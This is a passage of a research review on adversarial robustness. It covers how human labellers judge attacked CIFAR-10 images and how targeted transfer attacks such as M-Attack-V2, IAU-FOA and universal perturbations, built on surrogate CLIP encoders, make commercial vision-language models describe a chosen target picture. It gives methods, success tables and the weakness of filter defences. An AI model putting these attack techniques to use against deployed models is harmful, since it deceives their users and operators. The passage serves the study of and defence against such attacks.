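Standard robustness tests keep the original label for every attacked image, so if an attack changes the image's true class, a model that predicts the new class is marked wrong. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much this matters for CIFAR-10 at the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255. Their best network kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time, and misclassified the other 2,629 of the 10,000 test images.

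Three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 then labelled those 2,629 attacked images. The researchers counted an image as valid if two of the four labellers gave it its original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of those, most of the human labellers chose the same wrong label as the network.

| Outcome of the attack | Images | Share of the test set |
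|---|---|---|
| Network still gives the original label | 7,371 | 73.7% |
| Network is wrong and the original label still fits | 1,902 | 19.0% |
| Image no longer shows any class clearly | about 443 | 4.4% |
| Network and most people see the same new class | about 284 | 2.8% |

Only the images in the second row are clear errors. The images in the last row are not errors by the definition used here, because the network's label matches what people see.

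On average, the three people gave the original label to about 64% of the 2,629 images. If they had also labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy would have been 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues had separately fitted equations to the results of many training runs to predict how robustness grows with the size of the network and its training data. They used these equations to project the ceiling near 90% mentioned earlier. They concluded that the two limits probably have the same cause and that a perfect score is impossible.

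The match is suggestive, but 90.46% isn't a strict limit on the attainable score. The attack searched for changes that would mislead one particular network, and people only looked at the results. If a network's boundaries matched people's exactly, the attack would search for changes that mislead people. It might find them for more than 10% of the images, which would put the attainable score below 90%. The human figure also comes from only three people, all on the research team.

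Bartoldson and colleagues proposed leaving the invalid images out of the test. This raises their network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 percentage points. The network's new score may also be too high, because an attack that made an image invalid might have found a different change, within the same budget, that fooled the network and left the object clear.

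Other attacks make far fewer images unrecognizable to people. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested six people on photographs covered with geometric patterns. Although the patterns were easy to see, people's average accuracy stayed above 93% at every level of difficulty. Many of the models did much worse.

### People who disagree with one another

People don't all draw the true boundary in the same place. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated nearly 20,000 digit images near the boundaries that networks had learned. They designed some images to leave one network undecided between two digits, and others to make two networks confidently disagree. They then analysed 116,715 answers from 246 people, who could choose any digit from 0 to 9.

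For almost 80% of the images, at least four-fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits. On some images, people were split between the two, so one viewer saw a 3 where another saw a 5. If an attack produces such an image, it is unclear whether the true class has changed.

Wei and colleagues then adjusted networks to imitate individual people and used them to make images that two particular people would read as different digits. They tested 18 pairs. The two people split between the intended digits only about 3 percentage points more often than with the earlier images, but when they did split, each was about 12 points more likely to choose the digit intended for them. The true class of a borderline image can therefore depend on the viewer in a partly predictable way.

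### Robust networks still disagree with people

Changes computed on adversarially trained networks can shift people's judgements too. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether such networks have learned roughly the human boundary, using four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers. They took the networks two at a time and gave each a different target, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. They then searched the output of an image generator for pictures that each network would assign to its own target. Sixty people chose between the same two classes with no time limit, and each of the 1,008 pictures received ten judgements.

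The four networks agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of these judgements, whereas the majority of the other viewers predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. The networks' average had to be about 50%, because each picture was designed to make two of them disagree, so exactly one of the two matched whichever class a person chose. The informative result is that no network agreed with people much more often than the others did, even on pictures where all ten viewers agreed.

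Seventeen other robust networks give a fairer comparison because they were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. More robust networks did not agree with people more often than less robust ones did.

This is compatible with what Gaziv and colleagues found. Adversarial training trains a network to keep its label within a small distance of each training photograph, but doesn't directly constrain its labels for pictures farther away, and Reznik and colleagues' pictures didn't have to be near any photograph. The type of training may matter too. All the networks in the 2026 study came from tests with an L-infinity budget, and Gaziv and colleagues had found that networks trained with an L-infinity budget were much less effective at moving people to a chosen category than networks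 trained with an L2 budget.

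## Commercial vision-language models made to describe a chosen picture

An attack made on a surrogate model transfers only if the real model makes the same mistake. The inputs that fool the two models usually overlap a lot when any error will do, but little when the attacker needs one particular label. Vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in free text, have no list of labels to choose from, so attackers use a second picture as the target and try to make the model describe that picture instead of the one people see.

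### Wrong labels transfer more easily than chosen ones

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, were the first to study whether chosen labels transfer between large networks. They used three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, all trained on ImageNet. They picked 100 photographs that all five networks labelled correctly and gave each a target label far from the true one in meaning, such as "sea lion" for a pug.

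When photographs were altered using one network to cause any error, the other networks mislabelled 61% to 95% of them. When the alterations aimed for a chosen label, the network used for the search gave that label every time, but the others gave it for only 0% to 4% of the photographs. These changes were large, with a root mean square of about 23 grey levels, and making them even larger did not help.

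To fool both networks, an untargeted attack only has to move the image out of the region each assigns to the original class, while a targeted attack has to move it into the region each assigns to the target class. Liu and colleagues mapped these regions on a plane through the input space around one photograph of an anemone fish. The borders of the original class's region nearly coincided in all five networks, so an image that left the region in one network usually left it in the others too. Farther from the photograph, the networks assigned different labels. No network assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 labels on this plane, so a search confined to it would almost never find a label chosen in advance.

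The networks' loss gradients were nearly at right angles to one another, although their decision boundaries around the source class were similar. Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested that attacks transfer because models learn similar weights, but Liu and colleagues concluded that this was not the case for ImageNet networks.

Altered images that do fool a second network are mostly assigned to a few similar classes. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, examined 289,244 altered photographs that had fooled a network other than the one used to make them. About 71% received one of the five labels ranked highest for the original photograph. One of those five is the correct label, so most of the errors fell among four of the 999 wrong labels for that photograph. Of the altered photographs of dogs, 84% were classified as another breed. One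 of the two attacks allowed changes of up to 38 grey levels, so even large changes often moved an image only into a similar class.

These figures show why a chosen label rarely transfers by accident. Suppose a second network mislabels 80% of the altered images, and 71% of its errors go to the four nearest wrong labels. The remaining errors make up about 23% of all the images and are spread over 995 labels, an average of 0.023% for each label. An image that merely leaves its source region therefore has almost no chance of getting a particular distant label. The 0% to 4% that Liu and colleagues measured is low, but most of that range is well above 0.023%, so some of the evidence for the target did carry over.

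### Several surrogates and longer searches

Liu and colleagues reasoned that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another. They searched for the change to an image that gave the target label the highest average probability across four networks, then tested the changed image on a fifth.

| Network attacked | Target label, one surrogate | Target label, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|
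| ResNet-152 | 1–4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 0–3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% |

The ResNets were probably easier because the surrogates for each one included the other two. The changes were also larger than before, at about 30 grey levels, although larger changes alone had not helped when the attack used only one surrogate. On a slice through one of these attacks, the target regions of the four surrogates nearly coincided. The fifth network's target region had almost the same centre but was much smaller. An attacker who goes well past the surrogates' borders, towards the shared centre, therefore has a better chance of landing in the fifth network's region.

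The researchers also sent altered images to Clarifai, a commercial classifier with its own set of labels. They judged Clarifai's label to be close to the target for 18% of the images made with four surrogates and 2% of those made with one. The labels had nothing to do with the original picture for 76% and 57% of the images, respectively.

A contest at a machine-learning conference in 2017 confirmed that targeted attacks were hard to transfer from one network to another. In the contest's report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), one of the leading teams writes that its targeted attacks on single networks almost never made other networks give the chosen label. The contest's photographs later became a standard test set for this kind of attack.

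Part of the difficulty came from how researchers ran the tests. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes 2021 research that found earlier studies had stopped their searches after too few steps. Chosen labels transferred much better when the search continued, and better still when it raised the target's logit directly. The usual loss, −log pₜ, has a derivative of −(1 − pₜ) with respect to the target's logit. Once the surrogate gives the target a probability of 0.99, the derivative is only −0.01 and the search almost stops. When the search raises the logit directly, the derivative stays constant, so the search keeps moving deeper into the target region.

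*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports results for this simple attack on twelve pairs of surrogate and attacked networks. For the easiest pair, the success rate rose from 31.4% after 20 steps to 71.8% after 300. For the hardest, it rose only from 0.3% to 1.3%, so longer searches do not help much when the two networks differ greatly.

Later methods raised success rates further. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) used one ResNet as the surrogate and reports that Google's commercial image classifier gave the target label, or a similar one, for 48.6% of images altered with the paper's method, compared with 8.2% for PGD. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) aims for the target in many parts of the image as well as in the whole. This raised the average success of one attack from 8.2% to 18.3% when the surrogate was a ResNet and the attacked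 networks were vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and compare them with one another.

### A second picture as the target

A vision-language model can describe the same photograph in countless ways, so there is no single label whose score the attacker can raise. Description and classification also differ in theory. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) proved in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that every learnable classification task has either a defence or one attack that fools every defender with much less computing power than the attacker, but that this doesn't always hold for tasks with many valid answers.

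Most attacks on commercial models use a target picture y, although the attacker could instead choose a target sentence, as in the attacks on speech recognisers. An attack counts as successful if the model describes the altered image roughly as it would describe y. The source class is then what people see in the original picture x, and the target class is what they see in y.

The search takes place in image encoders that anyone can download. An encoder turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that images with similar content lie close together. Many of the surrogates come from the CLIP family, whose encoders learned to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. For encoders f₁ to f_M, the attacker looks for the change δ that maximises

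the average over i of cos(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(y)),

while changing no pixel value by more than the budget ε. The cosine of two lists is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose an encoder gives y the embedding (3, 4) and x the embedding (4, −3). Their dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so their cosine similarity is 0. If a small change to x moves its embedding to (4, 3), the dot product becomes 24. Both embeddings have length 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. The altered image's embedding is now very similar to y's, although people still see x.

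In a vision-language model, an encoder processes the image and passes the result to a language model, which writes the answer. If the encoder places the altered image near y, the language model receives little evidence that the picture shows anything else. The makers of commercial models do not give outsiders access to their encoders, so the attack depends on those encoders responding to some of the same patterns as the surrogates. They would do so if they had learned the useful but fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

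Using more surrogates also helps against commercial models. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that the success rate rises in a regular way with the number of surrogates, and that a group of CLIP encoders was enough for more than 90% success against GPT-4o.

### Why averaging over crops helps

M-Attack, which also succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4o, compares random crops of the two pictures instead of the whole pictures. A change that works only for the whole image may depend on exactly how the surrogate cuts it into patches. To work for many crops, a change has to put evidence for the target in many places, so it is more likely to survive when another model resizes and divides the image differently. The turtle's designers averaged over camera angles for a similar reason.

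Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found a weakness in M-Attack, which uses one new crop at each step. The gradients from successive crops were almost at right angles, even when the crops overlapped heavily, so the search kept changing direction. This happens because moving a crop by a few pixels changes what falls inside every patch, which almost completely changes a vision transformer's gradients.

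Their improved attack, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of several crops before each step. They describe each crop's gradient as the sum of a part shared by all crops and a part specific to that crop. Suppose the shared part has length 1, each specific part has length 3, and all these parts are perpendicular to one another. With one crop, the cosine between the gradient and the shared direction is 1/√10, or about 0.32. Averaging the gradients of nine crops leaves the shared part unchanged but reduces the specific part to length 3/√9 = 1, so the cosine rises to 1/√2, or about 0.71.

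In practice, the peculiar parts are somewhat correlated. If their average correlation is ρ and a single crop has variance σ², the variance of an average over K crops is at most

σ²/K + ρσ² × (K − 1)/K.

The first term shrinks as K grows, but the second approaches ρσ². In the example, σ² is 9, so with a correlation of 0.1 the bound never falls below 0.9, however many crops the attacker uses. More crops from the same surrogate also can't remove a direction that all its crops share but no other model responds to. Averaging over different surrogates can reduce it, so the two kinds of averaging complement each other.

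M-Attack also cropped the target picture heavily, so the target changed at every step. M-Attack-V2 varies the target only slightly and adds a few similar pictures as further targets. With these and some smaller changes, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients rose from nearly 0 to about 0.2.

### Results for M-Attack-V2

In an October 2026 version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google. Each test used a set of picture pairs, each with a source and a target. The main budget was 16 of 255 grey levels, and they also tried 4.

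| Model | M-Attack, 100 pairs, budget 16 | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs, budget 16 | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs, budget 16 | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs, budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 52% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 61% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 97% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 88% | 20% |

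Success fell sharply at the smaller budget, especially on the OpenAI and Google models. Carlini and Wagner, who had full knowledge of the ImageNet network they attacked, needed changes of only about 1.5 levels to make it assign a random label. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but an attacker who can't see inside the model evidently has to make much larger changes.

With only 100 pairs, a true rate of 60% could easily be measured as anything from 50% to 70%. In other experiments in the same paper, at the same budget of 16, the attack succeeded 68% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 58% on GPT-6 Luna, compared with 60% and 76% in the main tests. The test with 1,000 pairs gives the better estimate, and its scores were lower on all five models.

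The attack also worked when the source pictures were unlike ordinary photographs. Starting from chest X-rays, Zhao and colleagues succeeded 97% of the time on GPT-4o and 83% on Claude 3.7, both older models. Adding two surrogate models from outside the CLIP family raised success on the three GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 percentage points, which suggests that the CLIP encoders alone did not capture some of the features the GPT-6 models use.

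### Results for IAU-FOA

Jia, Qin and colleagues reported a stronger attack, IAU-FOA, in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026). It matches the altered image to the target both as a whole and part by part. Some parts of the altered image, such as a patch of plain background, may have no good counterpart in the target, and forcing a match could exploit a resemblance that only the surrogate detects. The attack therefore relaxes the matching requirement for such parts. It also averages over changes in brightness and colour, which imitate differences in how models prepare an image.

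The researchers compared it with M-Attack-V2 on the same 1,000 pairs, with a budget of 16. They first tested six commercial models and then, in August 2026, five newer ones.

| Models | M-Attack-V2 | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six earlier models | 53.7% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 24.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 29.6% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 75.6% |
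| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 81.2% |
| Average of the five newer models | 41.7% | 66.7% |

The average success rate was lower on the newer models, but not all of them resisted the attack better. IAU-FOA had succeeded on 69.6% of pairs against GPT-5.5, so the GPT-5.6 models were clearly harder to fool. But its success rate was slightly higher on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on the earlier Gemini 3.5 Flash (77.6%). OpenAI's models were the hardest to fool in both groups, and they made up three of the five newer models, compared with two of the six older ones.

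On a smaller set of 100 pairs, the full attack succeeded 85.5% of the time on the six earlier models. Removing the averaging over brightness and colour lowered the rate most, to 67.5%. Removing the part-by-part matching lowered it to 69.2%.

### Filtering the image first

A service could try to remove the attacker's change before its model receives the image. On the same 100 pairs, Jia and colleagues tested six filters, which reduced the average success of IAU-FOA from 85.5% to 68.8%. JPEG compression only reduced it to 80.3%. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, reduced it to 60.5%. The most effective filter, a neural network that reconstructs a clean image, reduced it to 58.7%.

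Zhao and colleagues tried a more drastic defense on older models, adding noise to the image and having an image generator remove it. At a mild setting, M-Attack-V2 still succeeded 72% of the time on GPT-4o but only 20% on Claude 3.7. At a strong setting, it succeeded 6% to 8% of the time on the three models tested, but the generator was close to making a new picture. Doing this to every upload would probably remove details that users want the model to see.

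These tests may also overstate the protection. An attacker who knew which filter a service used could include it in the averaging, as the turtle's designers did with defences that blur or resize an image.

### Why the same attack has different scores

M-Attack-V2 succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 97% of pairs in one paper and against Claude Opus 5 on 66.9% in the other. The two models may differ in how well they resist the attack, but the tests also differed in almost every other respect.

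| | Zhao and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models | GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 |
| Pairs in the main test | 100 | 1,000 |
| Target pictures | the 2017 contest's collection | COCO, a collection of everyday photographs |
| Model that judged success | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-4o |
| Similarity required | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Surrogates | four CLIP encoders | three CLIP encoders and two other models |

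The threshold could greatly affect the success rate. Suppose a judge gives five answers similarity scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.8. The attack succeeds three times out of five, or 60%, with a threshold of 0.3, but only once, or 20%, with a threshold of 0.5.

Scores also depend on which pairs are used. Jia and colleagues tested IAU-FOA, M-Attack-V2 and a third attack on the six earlier models. All three scored about 10 points lower on 1,000 pairs than on 100, apparently because the smaller set contained easier pairs.

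The surrogates probably don't explain the lower scores. When Zhao and colleagues ran M-Attack-V2 with the same five surrogates as Jia and colleagues, its success rose from 60% to 74% on GPT-6 Astra and from 61% to 62% on GPT-6.1 Sol. The stricter threshold and the different judge probably explain much of the gap, but neither paper varied them separately. The percentages are therefore much more reliable for comparisons within each paper than between the two.

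### What counts as describing the target

In Jia and colleagues' tests, the attacked model described both the altered image and the target picture in no more than 25 words. The judge then rated how similar the two descriptions were. It read only text, so the altered image could not mislead it directly. But similarity is a looser standard than the exact transcript that Carlini and Wagner required of a speech recogniser, and different judges may apply it differently.

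Zhao and colleagues also measured how often an answer matched at least a quarter, at least half, or all of the keywords that people had written for the target picture. Matching a quarter of the keywords is a poor test by itself, because two unrelated photographs may both contain a person, a tree or water. An older attack called AttackVLM scored 13% to 17% on this test against GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, although the judge counted at most 3% of its attempts as successes.

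Under the strictest version, which requires the answer to include all the keywords, M-Attack-V2 succeeded for 20% of pairs on GPT-6 Astra, 16% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 48% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The judge's success rates were 60%, 61% and 97%. In many attacks that the judge counted as successful, then, the model described something like the target but missed part of it. An answer can also miss a keyword because the model used different words, so the strict measure probably understates how well the attack works.

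Both measures compare the answer only with the target. A classifier that gives the target label does not also give the source label, but a description can include both. If a model described a dog beside a faint image of a boat, the answer might count as a success for the target "boat" even though the model had also recognised the dog.

### What people notice

The definition of the attack also requires that people still see the source picture. Zhao and colleagues ran two studies of whether people could detect the changes.

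In one study, ten people each viewed 40 images, ten from each of four attacks with a budget of 16. All 40 images were perturbed, but the researchers told participants that exactly half were and asked them to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. Participants selected 32% of the M-Attack-V2 images and 30% of the M-Attack images, compared with 54% and 84% for two older attacks. Because everyone had to select half of the images, the average across the four attacks had to be 50%. The 32% figure therefore shows that M-Attack-V2 is less conspicuous than the older attacks, but it doesn't show that people overlook the changes in the other 68% of its images.

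The other study is more informative because half of its images were unaltered. People identified 42% of the images altered by M-Attack-V2 and wrongly suspected only 2% of the unaltered ones. With a budget of 8, they identified 27.4% of the altered images and wrongly suspected about 7% of the unaltered ones. People who were looking for alterations therefore noticed some but missed most. Someone with no reason to be suspicious would probably notice fewer.

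Neither study checked what the pictures showed, although this determines their true class. Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments suggest that people usually still recognise the original object after changes of up to 16 grey levels. However, Zhao and colleagues observed that successful perturbations tended to contain clearer shapes related to the target. If people can make out such a shape, a model that mentions the target is entirely wrong only if it mentions nothing else.

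### A model that noticed the change

M-Attack-V2 succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, even though the model reasons before answering and can zoom in on parts of an image. In some cases its output mentioned suspicious artefacts, and in one the model enlarged an area it had marked as uncertain. Its final answer still described something close to the target picture.

Zhao and colleagues explain that reasoning in text does not change what the encoder passes to the language model. Zooming in produces a new view, but the attack averaged over many crops, so an enlarged part of the image may contain the same misleading evidence. More reasoning did not help GPT-5 either. The attack succeeded 100% of the time at the lowest reasoning setting, 96% at the middle one and 99% at the highest.

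Noticing an artefact could still be useful if the model acted on it, for example by warning the user or declining to describe the image. The success rate is the same whether or not the model adds a warning to the target answer.

### One change for many pictures

M-Attack-V2 and IAU-FOA search for a new change for every source picture. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, instead looked for one change per target that would work on any picture, much as the designers of the toaster patch looked for one sticker that would work in any scene. Their change covers the whole image and stays within a budget of 16 grey levels. For a target picture y, they minimise

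the average over source pictures x and encoders f of [the distance between f(x + δ) and f(y)].

The universal change is developed on a small set of source pictures and tested on others. This is harder than attacking one picture, because the search can't rely on that picture's peculiarities. In one example, an earlier attack made models report a cat by exploiting shadows in the picture it was designed for. The same change failed on a different picture, while the universal change made models report a cat against several backgrounds.

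An attack that treats every target patch as equally relevant works poorly in this setting, because most parts of an arbitrary picture have nothing to do with the target. Lu and colleagues therefore give more weight to the parts of each altered picture that already resemble something in the target. They also start each search from a change prepared on many other targets, so the search needs only a few source pictures. On pictures not used in the search, their attack's success rate exceeded that of the best earlier universal attack by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 points on Gemini 2.0.

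The computation saved by a universal change matters little to someone who wants to alter a few pictures, because a light version of M-Attack-V2 took about 24 seconds per picture on one graphics card. A universal change is more useful when the attacker has thousands of pictures to alter, or can't see them in advance, as with live video.

Making a model report a chosen subject is also much easier than making it write chosen words. *VisInject* (2026) tested universal changes on small open vision-language models, again with a budget of 16. The altered image changed the answer in at least 99% of cases on every transformer-based model tested, and a judge considered the change substantial in 46% to 79%. But the attacker's exact phrase appeared in only about two of 6,615 pairs of answers (0.03%), and counting looser versions of the phrase raised this to 0.76%.

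The few successes came from screenshots and scanned documents whose content already resembled the attacker's phrase. Using four surrogates instead of three raised the share of disrupted answers from 66.2% to 74.7%, but the share containing some version of the phrase fell slightly, from 0.86% to 0.71%.
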